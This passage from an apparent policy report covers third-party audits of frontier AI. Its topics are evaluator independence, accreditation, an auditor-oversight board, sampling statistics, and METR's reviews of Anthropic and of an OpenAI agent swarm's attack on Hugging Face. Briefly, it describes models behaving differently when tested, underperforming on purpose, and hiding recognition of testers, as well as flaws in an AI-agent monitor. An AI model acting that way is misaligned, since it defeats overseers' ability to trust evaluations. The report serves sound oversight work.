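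In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that an evaluator could comply with AEF-1 and still be thoroughly compromised. The employment check does not cover recent jobs at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator owned by a competitor of the developer must disclose this, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. The rules on relatives, friends and colleagues are weak, and an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who co-founded the developer and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. While he is assessing the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

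Most of these gaps have an obvious remedy, such as a cooling-off period or wider disclosure. The exception is that evaluators may worry about future access. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 cannot prevent this, and neither can any other code of conduct that binds only evaluators.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter with over 100 signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its terms, frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant business with them. Accenture would probably fail the last condition because it is a major customer of Anthropic.

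### From the standard to the state

Someone also has to check that the auditor is competent. The ISO/IEC 17000 series sets requirements for each kind of body that might do assessments: ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems, 17065 for certifiers of products and 17024 for certifiers of people. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI.

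These standards form a chain. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman could issue an accredited certificate because ANAB, an American accreditation body, had examined Schellman. Accreditors typically review a certifier's procedures and staff records, watch its auditors at work with a client, and return regularly. They can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Accreditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditors from other countries check whether they comply. These checks also help certificates gain acceptance abroad.

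Countries organize accreditation differently. Each EU member state appoints a single national accreditation body, so a certifier can't choose a more lenient one at home. This body must not seek profit or compete with the bodies it accredits. In February 2026, the European Commission updated the list of standards that support these rules. In the United States, accreditation is largely private, and government agencies decide for themselves which accreditors to trust.

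Each body in the chain mainly examines the one directly below it. ANAB examines Schellman, and Schellman examines Anthropic's management system, so nobody in this chain has to test the model. A reader who sees "accredited certification" may wrongly assume that the model had to be tested.

| Standard | Who must meet it | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company that builds or uses AI | Procedures | In use since 2023 |
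| EN 18286 | A provider of high-risk AI in the EU | Procedures | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| AIUC-1 | A company that offers an AI agent | Procedures and the agent's behaviour | In use, with quarterly tests |
| ISAE 3000 | An assurance practitioner | Conduct of the engagement | In use, not specific to AI |
| AEF-1 | An outside evaluator | Access, independence and transparency | Voluntary; SecureBio has adopted it |
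| ISO/IEC 17025 | A testing laboratory | Competence and suitable methods | In use, not specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certifier of AI management systems | Competence and impartiality | In use since 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | An accreditation body | Competence and impartiality | In use, not specific to AI |

Most of the accreditation chain is missing for evaluators who test the behaviour of frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. General laboratory accreditation would cover record-keeping and staff training, but an accreditor needs its own experts to judge whether a test for scheming is any good.

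Two proposals would start to fill the gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and additional endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or information security. People without the credential could still do limited technical work, which would let the field train newcomers and draw on university researchers. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to take proficiency tests, preferably hidden among their ordinary work. An examiner could plant a known flaw in a model's safeguard and see which evaluators find it. They would also limit each approval to specific kinds of work, so a body approved to assess AI tutors would need separate approval to assess models' hacking abilities.

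If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the standards authority they are planning, they would control who is allowed to audit them.

### How America inspects its accountants

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly supervised themselves by reviewing one another's work. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body supervised by the SEC. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board. The board writes auditing standards, which the SEC has to approve, and it inspects auditors and can fine or ban them. A levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for its work.

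The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms that audit listed companies at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits at random and others because they look risky. They read the working papers and question the audit team, concentrating on the parts most likely to go wrong rather than repeating the whole audit. The published report lists the audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Criticisms of the firm's wider quality controls stay confidential if it fixes the problems within 12 months.

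According to the board, inspectors found at least one such failure in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the rates were 26% and 20%.

A deficiency means that the auditor signed off without enough evidence, but the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors pick many audits because they are risky, so these deficiency rates do not apply to audits in general. The fall from 2023 to 2024 could reflect better work, a different mix of audits or more forgiving inspectors.

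The figures do show that a mature profession, with detailed standards, licences and two decades of inspections, still often signs opinions it has not properly supported. AI auditors would be unlikely to do better with none of these. Without the inspections, the public would have little idea how common the problem was.

An auditor can also cheat on an inspection. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential information from people at the PCAOB about which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and altered its working papers. It paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. An AI auditor that learned which audits a supervisor planned to review could also alter its records beforehand.

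In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and transfer its work to the SEC, but the measure did not pass the Senate.

### A similar board for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would set baseline standards subject to government approval, accredit auditors, inspect their work, publish its findings, and fine auditors or revoke their credentials. To make it harder for any one country or industry to capture the board, several governments could appoint and remove its members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

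They also suggest a stricter type of inspection than accountants normally face, in which a separate auditor gets the same access and repeats the audit. If the two reach different conclusions from the same evidence, either one of them has made a mistake or the criteria are too vague. An inspector who only read the first auditor's notes on the chatbot's filter would not find a flaw that the auditor had overlooked.

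The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues propose would review some evaluations at random, some because a mistake would have grave consequences, and some after credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to reanalyse the evidence or run more tests at its own expense, and evaluators with serious or repeated failures would stop receiving new assignments. The body would not conduct evaluations itself, so that it never had to judge its own work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. This would be simpler to set up but would give one institution a great deal of power over who works in the field.

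There are so few AI developers that an AI board could not rely on an annual deficiency rate like the PCAOB's. If it inspected ten audits in a year and found two deficient, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The board should instead publish an account of each inspection, without details that could help an attacker.

Until a legislature creates such a board, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the quality of audits, at least quarterly. If AI companies funded the reports, whoever wrote them would have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit, so the other sources look preferable. California's scheme for designating verification organisations is a more official start.

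### Whether to standardise now

People who want common standards soon can point to how developers report results today. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes the chaotic weeks before a model's release, when a team might plan to run a test ten times, lose three runs to technical faults and report the results over five. The paper argues that a third party should run these tests using a standardised method. Without one, a buyer comparing two developers' scores may see a difference that comes from the test procedures rather than the systems. Standards also give auditors something to rely on when a client objects that a test was unfair.

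The first argument for waiting is that the science is in a poor state. A bad test is harder to remove once it becomes a standard, because developers have built their compliance around it and auditors have trained their staff to run it. Brundage and colleagues add that companies will optimise for whatever the standard measures, and that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities can change within months. If the standard for the chatbot's filter were a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous questions, a developer could train the filter to catch those questions and neglect all others.

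New York City's experience with hiring software supports this worry. A 2021 law requires audits of AI tools that employers use to select candidates, and its rules specify calculations by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The Center for Democracy and Technology reports that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. One local law is limited evidence, and its scope may be more to blame than its timing, but it shows that an audit can become compulsory and routine without achieving much.

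Early standards may also favour the organisations that write them. When NIST, the American standards agency, outlined a standard for testing AI, the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, responded. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended drawing on emerging practices such as those in the forum's own technical reports. This may well be good advice, since few organisations have tested frontier models more than the forum's members. But it would also leave the members with little to change while newer competitors had to adapt. In Europe, a complaint about the AI standards process went to the European Ombudsman after the complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. Evaluators have interests too. Staff of organisations that would have to follow AEF-1 helped write it, which might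 explain some of the leniency that Bak-Coleman found.

Slow work on standards can also delay a law. The European Union cited late standards when it postponed parts of the AI Act. If a law cannot operate without standards, the committee writing them effectively decides when it starts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, a draft with a positive result at the comment stage could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next edition. This brings a standard into use sooner, but leaves known objections unanswered until then.

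*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the same problem for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective policies by acting too early or leave society exposed by waiting. It favours rules such as California's SB 53, which let companies design their own safety practices but require them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

Several remedies would reduce the risk of standardising early. Brundage and colleagues want the goals of audits to be durable and general, and the methods to be flexible. An outcome-based rule might require that the chatbot give no serious help with a biological weapon to any customer, and let the auditor choose the best current way to check. However, auditors may disagree about what counts as serious help. Some common reference tests would still be useful if auditors also had to run tests of their own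 that the developer had never seen.

Kalkar and colleagues propose introducing requirements in stages. A standards body would first separate what auditors can already measure reliably from what they cannot, then add requirements as methods improve. This seems better than waiting until all the methods are ready, because some of the most useful rules require no new research. Auditors can already disclose who paid them, name the version they tested, publish their sample size and keep their notes for an inspector.

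Expiry dates would help keep test methods current. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is far too slow for a test of dangerous abilities. AIUC-1's owner revises it every quarter, but such frequent changes make results harder to compare over time. A test method could instead lapse after 12 months unless the standards body had published new evidence that it still worked. If the body missed the deadline, the developer's duty to be safe would remain, and auditors would have to justify their choice of method case by case. The rules on independence and record-keeping could last much longer, since conflicts of interest, such as a job offer from the company under audit, will be just as much of a problem in five years.

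## Carrying out an audit, step by step

Suppose a developer has agreed to an AAL-2 audit of its claim that the chatbot's safeguard blocks requests for help making a biological weapon. The auditor has to plan the order of the work carefully, because some decisions lose their value if anyone makes them after seeing the results.

### Agreeing the terms

The contract should state the audit's question, the systems and dates it covers, the people and records available to the auditor, and who may refuse a request. It should also settle in advance what the auditor may publish, because a developer that has seen a bad result has a reason to call more of the evidence secret. In METR's early 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's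 first Frontier Risk Report*.

If the developer withholds a record or drops a topic halfway through the audit, the auditor should be free to say so publicly and to explain whether it affected the conclusion. The developer and auditor should also agree on the number of tests and the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, an auditor who finds two failures in 300 requests may be tempted to explain one away or to keep testing until the failure rate looks better.

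### Rewriting the claim so that it could turn out false

The claim "our safeguard blocks dangerous requests" is too vague to test, because it would be true if the filter had stopped only two of them. A testable claim would be that in March the safeguard stopped at least 99% of the auditor's requests, including long conversations, in all five versions on sale, and that no customer had an exemption. The auditor would then know to look for a sixth version, an exempt customer or a block rate below 99% in any version, each of which would refute the claim.

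In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving personal views, doubts that the field is ready for this. Cotra argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. They do publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

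This objection is serious when the claim being audited is that a model would never try to escape human control, because nobody has a settled way to measure that. It matters much less for claims about filters, exemptions or staff procedures. An auditor can also divide a large claim into smaller ones. METR's four-company exercise separately examined what harmful actions AI agents inside a company could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. An auditor can check much of the agents' opportunity by looking at permissions and monitoring, even if their motives remain uncertain.

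### Listing the systems and records

The auditor next asks for a list of every model version in use, including versions only staff can access, with the date each came into use and the filter applied to it. The auditor also asks for a list of records such as training logs, alerts, exemptions, filter changes, and test results, including results from tests the developer abandoned.

The developer's safety team will probably write both lists, so the auditor should compare them with records that other people keep for other reasons. Customer invoices or server permissions may show a version missing from the inventory. The auditor should also choose its own samples, because a developer picking 20 alerts to show how well its staff respond may pick the 20 they handled best.

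Auditors need to note where each record came from and whether the public can see it. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR tries to mark every point where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. Readers can then tell which parts of the reasoning they can check themselves.

### What a clean test result proves

If the auditor sends 300 dangerous requests and the safeguard stops them all, its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the safeguard fails with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 requests.

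| Independent requests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would then need about 475 requests to support "below 1%".

Even a low failure rate may not be good enough, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor should therefore report both the failure rate and how many attempts a determined attacker could make before the developer closed the account.

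The same arithmetic applies to records. If the auditor draws 60 alerts at random from several thousand and finds that staff handled all 60 properly, it can say with 95% confidence that staff mishandled less than about 5% of all the alerts.

The requests must be independent, which is easy to get wrong. An auditor might write 30 questions and have a model reword each one ten times. If the safeguard treats all ten wordings alike, the auditor has in effect run 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

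### When the tests do not resemble real use

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 90% of attackers ask short, direct questions, which the safeguard always stops, while 10% build up to the question over a long conversation, which gets past the safeguard one time in five. The true failure rate is 2%. An auditor who sends 30,000 short questions will see no failures and report a rate below 1 in 10,000, which is at least 200 times too low. Sending another 30,000 short questions would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

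A model that behaves differently when it is being tested creates the same error even when the requests are perfectly realistic. The effects Transluce measured, such as extra caution towards apparent employees of AI laboratories, were small on average.

When failures are rare, a small difference in how a model responds to testers and ordinary users can greatly affect what an audit finds. Suppose a safeguard fails on 2% of requests from ordinary users but on 0.1% of requests from people the model classifies as testers. An auditor classified as a tester has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests, compared with about 0.2% for an auditor classified as an ordinary user.

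An auditor can check whether a system treats users differently by sending identical requests from accounts that look like those of a student, a hospital and an AI researcher, and comparing the results. The auditor would need roughly 1,100 requests from each kind of account to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 4%.

The auditor can also look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR determine that this was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*). Reviewing the reasoning is less useful with newer models, because their reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised a tester, and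 a checklist depends on the developer's honesty.

Chiodo's proposal to sample unobserved behaviour would avoid much of this difficulty, because real users do not look like testers. But Steinhardt objects that it would miss problems that have not happened yet. Random samples are also a poor way to find rare problems. If one conversation in a million involves a biological weapon, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a conversation.

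Random samples of real use are still valuable for measuring common behaviour, such as how often a chatbot flatters its users. They can also make tests more realistic. Once the developer has removed personal details, an auditor could write test conversations that copy the length, tone and spelling mistakes of real ones and include the dangerous question. For rare dangers and unreleased models, the auditor needs deliberate attacks.

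### Checking one source against another

Auditors read documents to learn what the company intended, check logs to see what its systems recorded, and interview staff to help explain any difference. Suppose the written procedure requires someone to read every alert within an hour. The log might show that staff closed most weekend alerts on Monday morning. An engineer might then explain that the night shift lost its access to the alerts in a reorganisation. The auditor could test whether weekend alerts are read on time by sending a dangerous request on a Saturday and timing the response.

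Interviews work better when the auditor speaks to people separately and asks about the last real case. "What did you do with the most recent alert?" is harder to answer from the manual than "What is the procedure?" The auditor should also trace each figure to its origin, because a risk report, a board paper and a manager's answer count as one source if they all repeat a number from the same dashboard.

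### Correcting the facts and stating the conclusion

The developer should read the draft before publication, because an outside team will misunderstand some things. It should have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out factual errors and confidential information. The auditor should record each change the developer requests and its own response. If the developer disagrees with a judgement, it can publish a reply.

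In the conclusion, the auditor should state which versions and dates it covers, what evidence supports it and what the auditor accepted without checking. The auditor should also list what would invalidate the conclusion. For the chatbot, the list might include a new model, a change to the filter, a new kind of customer account or the discovery of an exemption.

In March 2026, METR reviewed two dated versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to publish an updated review if the public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. This saves work, but somebody outside the company should decide whether each new model falls within the scope.

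### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the fullest public example of much of this procedure. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how far AI itself was responsible. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

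The answer mattered under Anthropic's own safety framework, which has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The threshold covers both actual progress and progress the company expects, and AI must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied figures on headcount, computing and the use of AI. METR's list of other material, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could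 decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. It disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

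For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees could first use them, which was useful because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, but the internal models make a lasting acceleration hard to deny.

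The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty was distributed across the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or that those models may be less tuned to the tests than their competitors are.

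METR combined these figures with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

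The interviews and staff polls show why an auditor needs several kinds of evidence. One researcher said he or she could try far more ideas because AI saved a day or two of programming on each. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People who write code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, so the company's models won't necessarily improve 12 times faster.

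### What readers cannot check

Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of improvements in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that publishing them could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

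The loss matters most for predictions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important finding for policy, but readers cannot see the details about bottlenecks. They can better assess the estimate of 1.9, because METR could explain how much it depended on each assumption.

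Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, midway through and before METR had reached a conclusion about it. The timing doesn't suggest that the answer was embarrassing. But a company that can drop a question midway could also do so when the answer is embarrassing, and a proper audit contract should prevent this.

### A true statement that misled

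On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. The public version of Anthropic's risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

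"Less than two" accurately described the central estimate, so an auditor who checked only whether the public sentence was literally true might have passed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

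Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, went further and concluded in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR measured against the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, METR's ratio would overstate progress against the threshold. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

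The assessment alone was closer to an evaluation than an audit, because METR estimated a rate without judging it against a requirement. The review of the risk report added that judgement. Together they seem to reach AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2. METR spent 11 weeks on the work, spoke to a range of staff and saw training and computing records that few outsiders see, all of which fits AAL-2. But it put in only about half a person-year, tested no unreleased models and depended on records that Anthropic supplied and could withhold. METR could probably have noticed careless or one-sided analysis in the material it saw, but could not have ruled out deliberate concealment.

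### Investigating after an incident

In August 2026 METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, working for OpenAI. An incident investigator must find out what happened while the company is still working it out, so speed matters more than in a routine audit.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research conducted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. METR could therefore describe the attack but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the causes.

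| | Anthropic assessment | OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much faster is research progressing? | What did the agents do, and why? |
| Time | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time people | Six days on site, three people |
| Main evidence | Test scores, company records, about 15 interviews | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts |
| Important limit | Most of the best evidence redacted | Narrow scope and too much data to read |

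The transcripts included the agents' unedited reasoning, which is excellent evidence of what the agents were trying to do. But three people reading only on those six days would each have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The data also missed a small part of the relevant activity.

Only one visit was planned, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, first to clarify how it had assembled the data and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps. On the third visit, the investigators learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. A contract for this kind of work should guarantee return visits, so that investigators can correct such mistakes without depending on another invitation.

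OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report had over 100. METR stated that, except as noted in the text, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. After OpenAI commented, METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone, which went beyond correcting facts. METR admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

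METR has since said that a more thorough investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Narrower investigations could still come first and give the public the basic facts quickly. Both are worth having, as long as nobody treats the narrower one as proof that the company has solved the problem.

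### Keeping the conclusion up to date

An audit describes a system that the developer will soon change. Suppose the developer updates its chatbot every week, and each update has an independent 2% chance of breaking an assumption behind the audit. The chance that all the assumptions still hold is 59% after six months and 35% after a year, even though the certificate stays the same.

The developer can notify the auditor of every change on the agreed list, and the auditor can then repeat the tests that the change might affect. This fails when nobody realises that something has changed. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse. The gap had lasted 11 months before the company noticed it, so a duty to report changes would not have revealed it sooner.

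Continuous monitoring could catch such a gap much sooner. An automated system sends the chatbot dangerous requests every day through ordinary accounts and alerts the auditor and developer simultaneously if the chatbot answers one. If a fault had switched off the filter for 1% of traffic, 100 requests a day, spread randomly across all traffic, would have a 63% chance of reaching the unfiltered part on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. The auditor would need to vary the requests and accounts so that neither the model nor the developer's staff learned to recognise them.

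Monitoring can also cover things testers never see, such as new exemptions, unexplained computer use and unopened alerts. Brundage and colleagues expect monitoring at AAL-3. It is less useful for judgements that need a person, such as whether managers are pressing the safety team to sign off early, so interviews and full audits would still need to be repeated.

An auditor who relies on a monitor should attack it as well as the model, because the monitor can fail too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The auditor should test the monitor again after each repair.

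## Reporting the findings and getting them acted on

The auditor of the chatbot's biological weapons safeguard has finished testing. The filter stopped more than 99% of dangerous requests in the five versions the developer listed. But the auditor discovered from customer invoices that 12 customers use a sixth version, which has no filter. The auditor has to describe this gap clearly enough for the developer to fix it and for hospitals to judge it, without showing an attacker where to find an unfiltered model.

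### What a usable report contains

The first page should give the conclusion, which here is that the claim is false because some customers can reach the model without the safeguard. It should also list the assurance level, the versions and dates covered, and the exclusions, such as the security of the weights. Many readers will stop there, and they shouldn't come away thinking the auditor examined the whole company.

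The report should quote the audit criteria in full, say who wrote them, and list the access the auditor received and any that the developer refused. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, found that most existing reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which covers audits of large online platforms, requires auditors to annex their contract to the report and disclose any changes made to the contract during the audit. AI audits could easily copy this rule, and readers could then see whether a developer had narrowed the scope partway through.

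American government auditors build each finding from a criterion, a condition, a cause and an effect. In the example, the criterion is that no customer may use the model without the filter. The condition is that 12 customers do, the cause is that sales staff can grant exemptions on their own, and the effect is that anyone with access to those accounts could get answers the filter would have stopped. If the report left out the cause, the developer might switch on the filter for these 12 customers but still let sales staff grant new exemptions on their own.

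The developer may reply that all 12 are reputable drug companies. The auditor should quote that reply and explain why it did or did not change the conclusion. The report should also include disagreements within the audit team, since a reader would want to know that the biologist thought the danger was severe and the security engineer did not.

### Who gets which version

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to outsiders. The auditor should send the full report directly to the board, because executives who wanted to release the system could otherwise soften the report before the board sees it.

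| Reader | Version | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Board and executives | Everything, including the attack methods and the names of the 12 customers | Order and pay for repairs |
| Regulator | Everything, with the working papers on request | Check the repairs and use legal powers |
| Customers | The public version, plus confidential details about the versions they use | Add their own controls or stop using the product |
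| Public | Conclusion, scope, exclusions, every finding with its severity, the state of repairs and a list of redactions | Judge the developer and the auditor |

Publication can wait briefly while the developer fixes a dangerous problem. The contract should limit this delay, perhaps to 30 days, or the developer could hold back bad news by never finishing the fix.

### Redacting secrets without hiding bad news

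A developer can fairly ask to remove instructions for an attack, security details, trade secrets and personal data. It should not be able to remove the conclusion, the existence or severity of a finding, the number of failed tests or the fact that a repair is overdue. If a detail is dangerous, the auditor can usually replace it with a vaguer one. For example, a report can warn a hospital that "splitting a question across several chats sometimes defeats the filter" without giving enough detail to carry out the attack.

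Each redaction should have a short note on what kind of material is missing, who asked for its removal, who made the decision and whether the conclusion depends on it. The note should also give a date for reviewing the decision, because an attack method may be safe to publish once the developer has blocked it. METR secured some of these disclosures in its redacted assessment of Anthropic. Several harmless details can together reveal a secret, as developers will point out, so somebody has to check the whole public version for this. That risk calls for careful editing but does not justify dropping a finding altogether.

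These rules achieve little if the developer writes the report. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that outside testers gave Google DeepMind their analyses and raw data, and the company's experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. A reader of such a report cannot tell whether the testers would have rated the harms the same way.

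### How often developers respond in public

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler tried to measure what happens after outsiders report a problem. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

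The researchers classed 211 of these findings, a minority, as adverse, meaning they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for responses to 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

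The researchers found no specific and proportionate response of this kind to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little more with the findings. The researchers could document some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure measures public documentation, and the true rate of inaction could be far lower. A company may fix a flaw without crediting the person who found it, or keep quiet because describing the repair would help attackers. It may also have known about the flaw already. If developers had silently fixed half of the 154, the real response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The sample may also lean towards unrepaired problems, because flaws reported privately and fixed before release may never be published, but private reports that developers ignored are missing as well. Whether a response was "proportionate"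 is partly a matter of opinion, and Casper has long argued for deeper audits.

Even so, the study is good evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer has dealt with a known danger. A hospital that isn't told about a repair can't consider it when deciding whether to keep using the chatbot.

### Problems that developers fixed

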